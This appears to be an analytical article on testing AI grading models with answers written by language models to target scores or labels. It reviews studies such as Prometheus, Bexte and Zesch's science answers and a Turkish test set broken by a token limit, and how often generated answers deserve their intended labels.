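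The standard also changes, because Prometheus was trained on the scores GPT-4 aimed for when writing answers but is compared on the other three sets with the scores GPT-4 gave when grading them. On Feedback Bench, the target scores correlate at 0.86 with Prometheus's scores and at 0.74 with GPT-4's. If the two models' deviations from the targets are unrelated, their scores for the Feedback Bench answers should correlate at about 0.86 × 0.74 = 0.64. The change of standard alone could therefore explain more than half of the drop. Comparing Prometheus's scores with GPT-4's on the Feedback Bench answers would test this, because the material and the spread would stay the same.

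Scores from people give a more useful comparison. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues report how well each judge's scores correlate with human scores on FLASK:

| Judge | Feedback Bench (target scores) | FLASK (human scores) |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Prometheus 13B | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

GPT-4-1106 ranks last on Feedback Bench but first on the human scores. A narrower spread of scores on FLASK would lower all four correlations, but it wouldn't by itself reverse the order. The trained judges may do better on Feedback Bench because the material is familiar, because they have learned the mistakes GPT-4 makes when writing answers to target scores, or both. A developer who used Feedback Bench to choose a judge for real answers would probably have picked Prometheus 2 over GPT-4, which the human scores suggest would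 have been a mistake.

### What 45 human-scored answers can show

The original Prometheus study also compared AI graders' scores directly with people's. Nine paid annotators, in three groups, scored 45 answers drawn at random from Feedback Bench, Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, each with its own rubric. Prometheus's scores correlated with theirs at 0.897, GPT-4's at 0.882 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's at 0.392.

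With only 45 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus and from 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4. The results show that both are better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose interval is 0.11 to 0.61, but the sample is far too small to show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 is better, or to rule out a moderate difference between them.

The sample also left out all mathematics and programming, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is hard to beat. In one of their examples, a C++ program is supposed to count how often a particular word appears in a file, but each word it reads overwrites the word it is looking for, so it counts every word. GPT-4 identified the mistake and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus described the program as correct and gave it a 5.

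These correlations also can't show whether Prometheus scored too harshly. The annotators preferred its written feedback to GPT-4's in 59% of comparisons, but when they rejected it, their main reason was that it was too critical.

We can learn little from the 45 answers about how accurate the target scores are. Only some of the answers came from Feedback Bench, and the reported correlations compare people's scores with judges' scores, not with the target scores. To find out how often answers deserve their target scores, people would need to relabel many more of them, as in the science study in the next section.

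### Later data sets built on the recipe

For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues reused the Feedback Collection for pairwise grading. They paired up the five answers to each instruction, which gives ten pairs, and labelled the answer with the higher target score as the better one. This assumes less than treating every target score as exactly right, because an answer can miss its target without changing its rank among the five.

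Even so, GPT-4-1106 disagreed with 14.5% of these labels on the matching test set, Preference Bench. Four of the ten pairs for each instruction are only one point apart. If all the disagreements were among those pairs, GPT-4 would have picked the supposedly worse answer in 36% of them. Five annotators reviewed 200 examples from the training pairs and found that the explanation matched the label 99.5% of the time. But GPT-4 had written each explanation to fit a label it was given, so this result doesn't show that the labels were right.

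More recent data sets change the writer, the language or the source of the correct score. Pombal and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the answers. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, used the RECON test set, for which other researchers had GPT-4o write answers to fit each score. Du and colleagues' data for CriticGen, a model that grades and rewrites answers, only partly follows this method.

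| Data set | Writer of the answers | Size | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Collection (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4V | 150,000 answers about images | Target score |
| M-Feedback Collection (Pombal and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 examples in each of five languages, plus 80,000 translations | Target score |
| RECON (used by Zubiaga and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 500 test items | Target score |
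| RefineData (Du and colleagues) | Several models, with GPT-5 filling gaps | 1.2 million graded examples | GPT-5's score after reading, if two other models agree |

Lee and colleagues trained their grader, Prometheus-Vision, on answers about images that were written to target scores, but they didn't test it on such answers. The test answers came from three models, and people or GPT-4V read them and assigned the scores treated as correct. On 45 answers scored by people, Prometheus-Vision's correlation with those scores was 0.67, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4V. Unlike Prometheus on Feedback Bench, it didn't outperform the model that had written its training answers.

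Pombal and colleagues chose Claude because it wrote more fluently than OpenAI's models in languages other than English. They reused the 1,000 Prometheus rubrics and had Claude write new instructions and answers directly in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. They also had it translate passages at five levels of quality. To make training pairs, they matched each answer scored 5 with every lower-scoring answer, and each 4 with the 2. Only one pair in five has scores a single point apart, compared with four in ten for Prometheus 2, so fewer labels should be wrong.

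Pombal and colleagues' results on book translations are good evidence that targeted answers can be useful for training. They compared each judge's ranking of real machine translations of book excerpts with the ranking from students' ratings. The 7B version of M-Prometheus had a Kendall's tau of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the Qwen model it started from and 0.39 for GPT-4o. On RewardBench, however, the 7B version was slightly worse than the original Qwen model. A grader can learn from answers that sometimes miss their target scores, because random misses partly average out over thousands of examples, but wrong targets do more harm in a test set.

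Zubiaga and colleagues compared tests that use answers written to target scores with tests that use answers scored by people. They translated the Feedback Collection into Spanish and Basque and trained several small judges on it. In English, this training raised the judges' average correlation with RECON's target scores from 0.60 to 0.84. On FLASK, where people set the correct scores, the same training made some larger models worse. It helped the smaller ones, but they still did worse than large models without it. GPT-4o, rather than GPT-4, wrote RECON's answers, so the benefit of training on this kind of data is not limited to answers from one version of one model.

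The trained judges also tended to score RECON's answers slightly above their targets. GPT-4o's deliberately weak answers may have been better than intended, or the judges may have been lenient. Professional translators corrected the Spanish and Basque versions of RECON, but the scores were still GPT-4o's targets. Zubiaga and colleagues themselves warn that model-written tests can be circular.

Du and colleagues started with real answers to reasoning and mathematics questions, written by models of different abilities. Where the answers to a question didn't cover the whole scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5 wrote extra ones for the missing scores. GPT-5 then scored these new answers like all the others, rather than automatically giving them their target scores. Du and colleagues kept an example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro independently gave it the same score as GPT-5.

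This method corrects an answer that misses its target, as long as all three models detect the miss. But like any filter that relies on judges, it leaves a test that is easier than real grading. GPT-5's scores as a judge on the finished test correlated with the correct ones at 0.92, much higher than GPT-4's 0.74 on Feedback Bench. However, GPT-5 had also supplied the correct scores.

Training on this data raised Qwen2.5-7B's correlation from 0.64 to 0.95 on Du and colleagues' own test, but only from 0.752 to 0.756 on Feedback Bench.

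## Whether answers written to a label deserve it: science answers marked by people

The Feedback Bench results suggest that many of GPT-4's answers missed their targets, but the graders there were all language models. A more direct check is to have people mark generated answers without knowing the targets. Bexte and Zesch (2025) did this in *Is Lunch Free Yet?* with answers to school science questions, and only about half of the answers deserved the label the generator had aimed for.

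To train a program to mark short answers to a new question, someone normally has to collect student answers and mark them by hand. Bexte and Zesch wanted to know whether a language model could supply the training answers with the labels already attached. A test set for an AI grader can take the same shortcut, using the requested label in place of a human mark.

They worked with SciEntsBank, a collection of students' answers to science questions. After leaving out questions that refer to pictures, they had 84 questions with about 43 student answers each. For every question, the language model DeepSeek-v2 wrote 100 answers for each of five labels, ten answers per request. The labels mean roughly this:

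| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | Answers the question correctly |
| Partially correct | Gives some but not all of the necessary information |
| Contradictory | Is wrong and explicitly contradicts the correct answer |
| Irrelevant | Discusses the subject but doesn't supply what the question needs |
| Non-domain | Has no subject content, such as "I don't know" |

These labels don't form a scale like the five scores in a rubric. A correct answer is better than a partially correct one, but the other three labels describe different ways an answer can fail. Having the same number of answers for each label still serves the same purpose as even score coverage.

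### The magnet question

Bexte and Zesch were two of the three annotators, and the third was a research assistant. They practised on student answers, where their majority label matched the official one well (a kappa of 0.83 to 0.95). They then marked 250 generated answers to each of three questions, 50 per label, in random order and without seeing the target label DeepSeek-v2 had been given. They used the label that at least two of them chose and settled the remaining cases by discussion.

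One question asks how a magnet can show whether a key is made of iron or aluminium. Each row below covers the 50 answers that DeepSeek-v2 wrote for one label, and the columns give the annotators' verdicts:

| Requested label | Correct | Partially correct | Contradictory | Irrelevant | Non-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 13 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| Partially correct | 13 | 17 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
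| Contradictory | 3 | 2 | 18 | 26 | 1 |
| Irrelevant | 1 | 4 | 6 | 37 | 2 |
| Non-domain | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 44 |
| Total | 29 | 38 | 34 | 102 | 47 |

The diagonal shows the answers that matched their target label, which total 12 + 17 + 18 + 37 + 44 = 128, or 51% of the 250. The targets were spread evenly, with 50 answers for each label, but the bottom row shows 102 irrelevant answers and only 29 correct ones.

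Validating a judge against the requested labels would be badly misleading, because even a perfect judge would match only 51% of them. With five equally common targets, chance agreement is 20%, so the perfect judge's kappa would be (0.512 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.39, which most testers would consider poor.

The other two questions went much the same way. DeepSeek-v2 hit the target with 138 of 250 answers about how the pitch of a plucked string changes when the string gets longer, and with 126 of 250 definitions of a controlled experiment. Over all three questions, its success depended heavily on the label:

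| Requested label | Answers that deserved it, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 57 (38%) |
| Partially correct | 49 (33%) |
| Contradictory | 58 (39%) |
| Irrelevant | 119 (79%) |
| Non-domain | 109 (73%) |

Asking for a correct answer or a partially correct one made almost no difference overall. Of the 150 answers DeepSeek-v2 was asked to make correct, the annotators judged 57 correct, 42 partially correct, 17 contradictory and 34 irrelevant. For the 150 it was asked to make partially correct, the figures were 53, 49, 15 and 33. The string question was the only one where asking for correct answers produced more of them, 22 compared with 14. A judge tested against the requested labels would seem unable to tell the top two levels apart, because the two sets of answers hardly differed.

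### How certain the human labels are

The annotators often disagreed about the generated answers. Kappa between two annotators averaged 0.76 over the three questions for student answers, but 0.47 for generated answers. On the controlled experiment question, the three annotators each chose a different label for 41 of the 250 generated answers. Bexte and Zesch attribute the drop in agreement to the greater variety of the generated text.

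The labels requested from DeepSeek-v2 agreed with individual annotators at an average kappa of 0.38, somewhat below the 0.47 between annotators. Some of the answers that missed their requested label are therefore ones that competent people could not label with confidence. This makes the generator look a little better, but it doesn't improve the test set, because a tester needs answers whose deserved label is reasonably clear.

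The results varied widely between annotators. On the controlled experiment question, one annotator agreed with the requested labels at a kappa of 0.63 and the other two at 0.26 and 0.22. With chance agreement again at 20%, those figures imply that the first annotator found about 70% of the answers on target and the others about 40%. The first annotator agreed better with DeepSeek-v2's targets than with either colleague, despite not having seen the targets. A developer who asks only one person to spot-check a generated test set therefore risks misjudging how many answers match their labels.

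### Why so many answers missed

The prompt was probably part of the problem. It gave DeepSeek-v2 the question and a description of the label but no reference answer, even though the description of "partially correct" mentions one. Its formatting rules also required each "correct answer" to be a bullet point, whichever label was requested. Bexte and Zesch reproduce a refusal from DeepSeek-v2 that cited this kind of conflict, between a request for irrelevant answers and a request for correct ones.

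Writing ten answers at once may also have caused errors. The correct answer to the string question is a single fact, that a longer string gives a lower pitch, yet 14 of the 50 answers meant to be correct contradicted it. Bexte and Zesch suggest that the model had difficulty producing several correct answers at once. A model that has to word one fact ten different ways may end up changing the content as well.

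The string question also leaves little room for a partially correct answer. None of the 40 student answers to it was labelled partially correct, yet DeepSeek-v2 had to write 100 such answers. A tester should check that each level makes sense for each question before asking for equal numbers of answers at every level.

The generated answers didn't read like students' answers either. They averaged 125 characters, about twice the students' 65, and ran to about 24 words although the prompt allowed at most 20. Their wording was also much more varied than the students'. Some contained so much jargon that it was hard to tell whether they were right. One answer about the plucked string discussed an infinitely long string with no medium to carry its vibrations.

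Other answers weren't written from a student's point of view. Asked for contradictory answers, DeepSeek-v2 sometimes explained why an answer might be contradictory instead of giving one. Asked for non-domain answers, it often wrote rhetorical questions, such as "Isn't that something scientists use to test ideas?" That example has some content about experiments, which may be why the annotators relabeled 22 of the 150 non-domain answers as "irrelevant". A few answers were in Chinese.

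Bexte and Zesch's more general explanation is that developers train language models to be accurate, so writing a wrong answer goes against that training. Newer models show the same tendency. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) reports a test of three small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, on 379 algebra questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. The models answered as students with five levels of mastery, and got between 96.8% and 100% of the questions right at every level.

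Training for accuracy can't fully explain why DeepSeek-v2's answers missed their target labels, because they missed just as often when it was asked for correct answers. It may have been poor at telling the labels apart. When Bexte and Zesch had it grade the real student answers, it called nearly all of them correct or partially correct, and did no better overall than a program that always gives the most common label.

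The easiest labels to write answers for were those that require the least knowledge of the question. An answer with no subject content can be almost anything, and an irrelevant answer only has to stay on the topic. A partially correct answer is harder because the writer has to know what a complete answer contains and leave out the right piece. A contradictory answer has to get the point of the question wrong. The annotators marked 61 of DeepSeek-v2's 150 attempts at contradictory answers as irrelevant because they didn't address that point.

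The same thing can happen at the bottom of an ordinary scale. Nebhi, Panesar and Bantilan (2025), in *End-to-End Automated Item Generation and Scoring for Adaptive English Writing Assessment*, trained a small Llama model to write English test answers at set levels of proficiency. Their example of a level 0 answer is little more than one letter repeated. The label is certainly right, but scoring this answer as a 0 doesn't show that a judge can recognise a bad attempt by a real learner.

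Asking only for a wrong answer also leaves open which mistake to make. Bexte and Zesch cite the "Anna Karenina principle", named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, that correct answers resemble one another but each incorrect answer can be wrong in its own way. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the mistakes that five models made on purpose with more than 74,000 student programs. All five produced a good variety of mistakes, but they differed in how closely these matched students' mistakes.

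### What relabelling was worth

Bexte and Zesch then measured how much harm the wrong labels did by training scoring programs on the generated answers and testing them on real student answers. Their best program used SBERT, a small language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program gives a new answer the label of the most similar answer in its training set.

They report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the answers with a given label the program finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. They averaged F1 over the labels so that rare labels counted as much as common ones. These are the averages for the three questions that people had marked:

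| Training answers | Source of the labels | F1 on student answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40 by students | People | 0.50 |
| 40 generated, in the students' mix of labels | Requested label | 0.20 |
| 40 generated, in the students' mix of labels | Annotators | 0.40 |
| 250 generated | Requested label | 0.06 |
| 250 generated | Annotators | 0.58 |

A program trained on the 250 generated answers with the annotators' labels did slightly better than one trained on 40 student answers. So the generated answers were useful, and the requested labels had been the problem. Relabelling also improved the other kinds of program that Bexte and Zesch tried, though by less.

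Correct labels alone did not produce the whole jump from 0.06 to 0.58. Relabelling also changed how many answers had each label, because the requested labels were evenly spread and the annotators' labels were not. Bexte and Zesch acknowledge this, and ran a further test with equal numbers at each label in both versions. With the requested labels, average F1 was still below 0.2 for every question, while with the annotators' labels it rose as the number of answers grew. The gain from 0.20 to 0.40 on samples of 40 is probably a fairer estimate of what correct labels add to a small training set.

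The hit rate of about 50% is a poor guide to how a current model would do. Bexte and Zesch used a small version (15.7 billion parameters) of DeepSeek-v2, a 2024 model, in compressed form. Their one prompt had no example answers, though they tried adding examples in early experiments, with limited success. They had people check the answers to only three of the 84 questions. Bexte and Zesch warn that a different model, prompt wording or number of answers per request could change the results.

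### What helps a generator hit its target

Generators seem to do better when they are strong models and when their instructions specify both what to get wrong and how bad the answer should be. No experiment changes these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

The closest match between targets and human marks comes from a much harder subject, competition mathematics. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write flawed solutions to problems that examiners mark from 0 to 7. The model received a correct proof, the marking scheme, one example of a proof that a person had deliberately spoiled, and a target for each item in the marking scheme rather than just a total. It could closely paraphrase the correct proof for items with full marks, but had to introduce an error worth the deduction wherever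 an item was to lose marks.

Two experts marked 50 of these proofs. The target equalled the experts' mark for 67% of them and was within one point for 83%. The experts gave the same mark to only 51%, but they never differed by more than one point. Most of the targets were therefore as good as a human mark, but about one in six was off by two points or more.

After writing a proof, Claude also criticised it under a separate prompt and revised it, stopping once it had accepted two versions in a row or completed five rounds. Ospanov and colleagues chose these limits by having people mark ten proofs at each of 13 settings. Weighted kappa was 0.58 with a single round, 0.88 at the chosen setting, and 0.57 to 0.74 with seven or nine rounds. Ten proofs per setting are too few to show much, and the best result from 13 small samples usually overstates the true value. The later check on 50 proofs gave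 0.78.

A generated answer that deserves its score may still be easier to grade than one with a flaw that a person designed. Ospanov and colleagues also wrote 48 flawed proofs by hand, and the judges they tested agreed slightly less with the correct marks on those than on Claude's proofs for the same competition (weighted kappa was 0.07 lower).

A related way to get wrong answers is to decide the outcome before writing. After its three models had failed to act like weak students, *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* broke each algebra solution into the pieces of knowledge it requires. A program then chose at random which pieces the imaginary student had mastered, which determined whether the answer would be right. A language model then wrote the student's reasoning to fit. Accuracy fell to between 44.1% and 85.2%, depending on the student's level. The program made this drop inevitable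 by setting the outcomes, so the drop doesn't show whether the reasoning resembles a real student's.

In *Leveraging Knowledge Profiles and Generative AI for Realistic Student Response Generation*, Ipçi, Nazaretsky and Käser (2025) used student knowledge profiles and representative examples to guide a language model as it wrote answers to a logic-proof exercise. One version of the method also drew on students' errors. The generated answers were less diverse than 585 real answers from a university course, and grading programs trained only on generated answers did worse than those trained on real ones. Adding generated answers to a small number of real ones helped significantly. These results are only indirect evidence about whether the answers deserved their labels, because a lack of variety would weaken the training even if every label were right.

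Real answers in the prompt can help, though they didn't always in Bexte and Zesch's early trials. Thuy, Benedetto and colleagues note in *Simulating Student Interactions for Virtual Pretesting with In-Context Learning* that models that simply play students of different levels match real students poorly. They got a better match by adding examples. *PS2* (2026) sets the level by changing the proportions in a blend of a strong model and a weaker one that makes student-like errors. It doesn't control the level through the prompt because results depend too much on the wording.

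The effect of a better generator shows up in an essay study from ETS. Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, had GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o write essays to each score from 1 to 6 on seven school writing tasks. Each request described the score and included five student essays that had earned it. No person marked the results. Instead, Zhang and colleagues compared the target scores with those from small scoring programs, one set trained only on student essays and another trained on essays from the generator as well. The table gives the range of weighted kappa over the seven tasks:

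| Essays scored | Program trained on student essays only | Program also trained on the generator's essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's, against targets | 0.29 to 0.69 | 0.87 to 0.95 |
| GPT-4o's, against targets | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.91 to 0.97 |

On student essays, the programs trained only on such essays reached 0.77 to 0.89. An even spread of scores normally raises weighted kappa, so the low figures for GPT-4 suggest that many of its essays missed their target scores. GPT-4o did better with the same instructions. The programs may also explain part of the low figures, because they were trained on few student essays at scores 1, 5 and 6 and may have graded those levels badly.

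The right-hand column doesn't show that the targets were correct, because these programs may have learned the generator's patterns, like the judges trained on the Feedback Collection. Zhang and colleagues also caution against treating the figures as proof of correct targets, and recommend having writing experts grade some of the essays. Adding generated essays to the training data made little consistent difference to the scoring of student essays.

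Very bad work is still difficult to generate, even with a real example to imitate. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Open Synthetic University Assignment Rubric and Submission Dataset*, made 10,000 imitations of computing assignments from Monash University in Australia. OpenAI's o4-mini first assessed a student's submission and its mistakes. It then wrote a counterpart for a similar, invented assignment, graded it, and revised it until its mark was close to the student's. In one example, the student had joined two database tables incorrectly, and the counterpart made the equivalent mistake with bus routes.

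To check the marks, Qian and colleagues had three OpenAI models grade real and imitated submissions and averaged their scores. Imitations of top submissions (80 or more out of 100) scored almost the same as the originals on average. Failing submissions (below 40) averaged 18, while their imitations averaged 48. Qian and colleagues conclude that the generator tends to write coherent, working answers and does not produce severe misunderstandings well. They advise against using the data to detect failing students.

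Chance errors in grading would explain some of this gap, because the failing group will include submissions that the graders happened to underrate. But such errors should also have lowered the scores of the imitations of the best work, and they didn't. The graders may also have been too generous to text written by a model like themselves. Qian and colleagues raise a similar worry about their tests of written feedback, which they compare to a "hall of mirrors".

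The failed imitations had already passed o4-mini's own check, so a model's check of its own answers is weak evidence that they deserve their labels. *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (Borchers, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) relied on the same kind of check. GPT-4o was given a rubric and human-marked examples, and wrote adequate and inadequate replies from tutors to students of different cultural backgrounds. When GPT-4o graded its own replies, it agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.83 to 0.92. Two people marking real tutors' replies had agreed at a kappa of about 0.75.

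Two labels that far apart should be easier to match than five, so the replies may well have fit their labels, but GPT-4o's agreement with itself can't establish that. The program that Borchers and colleagues trained on the replies did no better when they discarded those whose labels GPT-4o disagreed with, but they tested it on only 256 human-marked replies, too few to detect a small effect.

### Scoring the text after writing it

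A tester can avoid the problem of missed targets by not using the target as the score. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for software that matches freelancers to projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,019 freelancer profiles and 200 project briefs from specifications such as occupation, experience and tone. The specifications did not set how well each profile should fit each brief. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, read the finished texts and scored every pairing from −2 (severe mismatch) to 3 (optimal match).

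Three annotators independently scored 80 of the pairings. Weighted kappa averaged 0.79 between the model and an annotator, slightly higher than the average of 0.74 between two annotators. This is good evidence that a current model can score such texts about as consistently as people do. No model was asked to write a profile that deserves a 1, so these results don't show whether a model can do that.

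When answers are scored after they are written, the tester can't directly control the spread of scores. The tester has to generate more answers than the test needs, score them all, and keep equal numbers at each level. This also requires a competent scorer, which DeepSeek-v2 was not. Asking for a particular label is still useful for producing more of the rare answers, as long as someone checks the results.

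Correct answers to the magnet question were the scarcest, at 29 in 250, so a tester who wanted 50 answers at every label would need DeepSeek-v2 to write about 430 and people to mark them all. Collecting the answers from students would probably take far more work, since only one of the 40 student answers was contradictory, and at that rate the tester would need about 2,000 student answers to find 50 contradictory ones. Taking the correct answers from students and generating only the rare kinds would take less work than either, but then a judge could score well just by noticing which answers a model had written.

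## A broken test set that passed its statistical checks

A generator can also fail by producing no usable answer at all, and this can go unnoticed. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a mistake that Ballı, a software engineering researcher in Türkiye, made in building a test set. Each item had one good and one bad answer, which amounts to score-targeted generation with only two levels. Every model-written false answer was broken, yet several rounds of analysis made a false result look more convincing.

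### How the false result arose

Ballı was studying the biases of AI judges in Turkish and English. For each Turkish item, a language model received the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote two short answers to a question about it, one faithful to the text and one that contradicted it. Three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had to pick the faithful answer. DeepSeek also wrote the first set of Turkish answers. The English items came from HaluEval, a public collection of questions with right and wrong answers.

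A judge only has to reply with one letter, so Ballı limited its replies to five tokens. The code that requested DeepSeek's answers used the same function, so the limit also cut those answers off after about two words. Ballı later used Gemini as a second generator, through separate code without the limit.

GLM scored about 0.64 on 500 Turkish items, compared with 0.96 on the English ones. Gemini scored 0.99 and DeepSeek 0.85 on the same Turkish items. GLM appeared to be much worse at judging Turkish.

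The meaning of the 0.64 figure isn't entirely clear. Ballı calls it "selection accuracy" and mostly treats it as the share of items on which GLM picked the faithful answer. But Ballı defines selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels A and B become 1 and 2, and reports GLM's accuracy separately as 0.845. Both figures rose to nearly 1 once Ballı fixed the fault, so the main finding holds either way.

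### Why the checks seemed to confirm it

The effect had first appeared on 50 items, where GLM scored 0.54. With 500 items, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 0.68, far below the English score. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance in which items were sampled. The same faulty process had produced all 500, so the larger sample just measured more precisely how GLM handles broken items.

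Ballı then put together an explanation in three parts. GLM split Turkish text into fewer pieces than the other judges did, which counted against excessive splitting, a common explanation for a model's poor results in a language. Technical reports on the GLM family suggested that its models had seen little Turkish in training. DeepSeek's false answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, and Ballı reasoned that answers as short as DeepSeek's would do the most harm to whichever judge was weakest in Turkish. This explanation fitted the order of the three judges' scores, but it assumed that the items were sound and addressed only why GLM did badly on them.

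The difference between two words and 45 was the fault itself. Ballı writes that no aggregate check exposed the problem, but the length comparison did, and Ballı explained it away. Comparing lengths within DeepSeek's set would not have helped, because the limit had evidently cut off both kinds of answer, and the faithful ones also averaged 2.1 words.

Switching the generator from DeepSeek to Gemini also removed the five-token limit. With the same judges and task, GLM scored 0.61 on 200 items written by DeepSeek and 1.00 on items written by Gemini. This looked like the strongest evidence, and for a time Ballı treated it as the study's central result, interpreting it as an unexpected difficulty that GLM had with DeepSeek's writing. The experiment correctly traced the problem to DeepSeek's items, but it could not show whether the cause was DeepSeek's writing or the code that had cut it short.

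### What the raw text showed

Ballı finally read about twenty of DeepSeek's false answers. Most broke off after a polite opening, such as the Turkish for "of course". Across the set, 81.0% of the false answers were openings like this, 12.2% were exact copies of the faithful answer, and 6.8% were other fragments, so none was usable. The limit may have produced the copies by cutting off both answers after the same first words.

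These copies also make Gemini's score of 0.99 suspicious. A judge that guessed on pairs of identical answers and got every other item right would average only 0.94. Either the 0.99 measures consistency, or the faithful answer was usually in the position that Gemini favoured.

To correct the fault, Ballı gave the generator its own limit of 300 tokens and told it to leave out polite openings. These are the results on DeepSeek's Turkish items:

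| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Usable false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of false answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM, selection | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| GLM, accuracy | 0.845 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek, accuracy on its own items | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The 32-point gap between languages was false, but the judges may still be worse in Turkish than in English. GLM's corrected selection score comes from only 80 items, and scores this close to perfect mean the items are too easy to reveal a modest weakness.

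The English comparison set, HaluEval, was also flawed, and Ballı acknowledges not having read its items either. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a study of detecting errors from a model's internal activity, excludes HaluEval because always picking the shorter answer gets 95.9% of it right. People wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so they also differ in style. GLM may not have used these clues, but its 0.96 was a poor baseline for the Turkish score.

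The fault also distorted a bias that was probably real. Ballı had shown each judge the same faithful answer in two versions, one plain and one with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful. The table gives the share of items on which the judge chose the bullet point:

| Judge | English, 1–2 words | Turkish, 1–2 words | Turkish, 16 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
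| Gemini | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GLM | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

GLM favoured bullet points at both lengths, but less strongly on long answers. DeepSeek strongly favoured bullet points on answers of ordinary length, but its preference reversed on long ones. Someone who had only the cut-off Turkish answers would have concluded that DeepSeek slightly prefers plain text.

Ballı attributes these changes to length, which is plausible but not certain. Gemini wrote the long answers and DeepSeek wrote the short Turkish ones, so the writer changed along with the length. The two versions also always appeared in the same order, so a judge that favours one position would seem to have a preference about formatting. That position bias alone may explain Gemini's zeros.

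### The test oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Many programs have no automatic oracle, so a person has to check the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys work on this test oracle problem. One partial solution is to check a known relation between two outputs. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program gives the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234.

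Ballı applies this idea to test sets. If a program makes a bad answer by a fixed edit to a good one, such as changing a number, a second program can repeat the edit and confirm that the result matches. A person has to read bad answers that a model writes freely, because they have no fixed edit to repeat.

To demonstrate the difference, Ballı took 50 Turkish sentences containing numbers and had a program create a "bad" version of each by replacing the first number. The program skipped the replacement in 20 sentences at random, leaving the bad version identical to the good one. A text comparison found all 20 and cleared the other 30, without model calls or human reading.

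This result was certain in advance because the planted fault was an unchanged sentence and the check tests for unchanged sentences. The demonstration illustrates the idea well but provides no evidence about faults that nobody planned for, such as an edit that changes a number without making the sentence false.

The contrast with model-written answers is also smaller than Ballı suggests. The same text comparison would have found the 12.2% of DeepSeek's false answers that were copies. According to the documentation for DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, the interface through which programs use its models, every reply includes the reason the model stopped. That reason is "length" when the token limit cut the reply short, so one line of code could have flagged the truncated answers as they arrived.

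Barr and colleagues use the term "implicit oracle" for a check that catches obvious faults, such as a program crashing. Implicit oracles can catch model-written answers that are cut off, empty or copied. There is no mechanical check for whether a complete, fluent answer is wrong in the intended way, or deserves the score of 2 it was written for. Ballı's argument applies to faults that have no mechanical check, but a program could have caught the fault in this case.

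### Editing good answers instead

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents FBI, a test set of 2,400 GPT-4-Turbo answers with targeted edits, in 22 categories. One edit changes the year 1987 to 1887, and another replaces the formula πr² with 2πr. The edit should lower the score in 1,884 of the answers and make no difference in the other 516.

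GPT-4-Turbo wrote most of the edits from instructions for each category, and it sometimes made the wrong change or described a change without making it. Seventeen graduate students therefore checked the edits, using software that highlighted what had changed. This means the check is no longer automatic, but it is easier for a person to verify one highlighted change than to score a whole answer.

Because each fault is known, the results show which faults a judge overlooks. When GPT-4-Turbo scored single answers and explained its scores, it failed to lower the score for 80% of the answers with spelling errors, 54% of those with factual errors and 10% of the incoherent ones. With a rubric and a scale of 1 to 3, it missed 73% of the factual errors, perhaps partly because a short scale leaves little room to penalise a small fault. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

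When the judges could see the original answer as a reference, Llama 3 70B marked down nearly everything. It gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless edits and to at most 5% of the faulty answers in any of the four task types. The faulty answers alone would have made it look like the best judge.

The miss rates are out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared different kinds of judge, and some detected 95% to 98% of the fallacies inserted into answers. That test was different and possibly easier, so the figures don't directly measure progress.

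The main drawback of this approach is that the correct score is still unknown even when the fault is known. A wrong year makes an answer worse, but whether the answer deserves a 4 or a 2 depends on the rubric and on how much the year matters. Doddapaneni and colleagues therefore test only whether the judge's score falls or, when the judge compares two answers, whether it picks the original.

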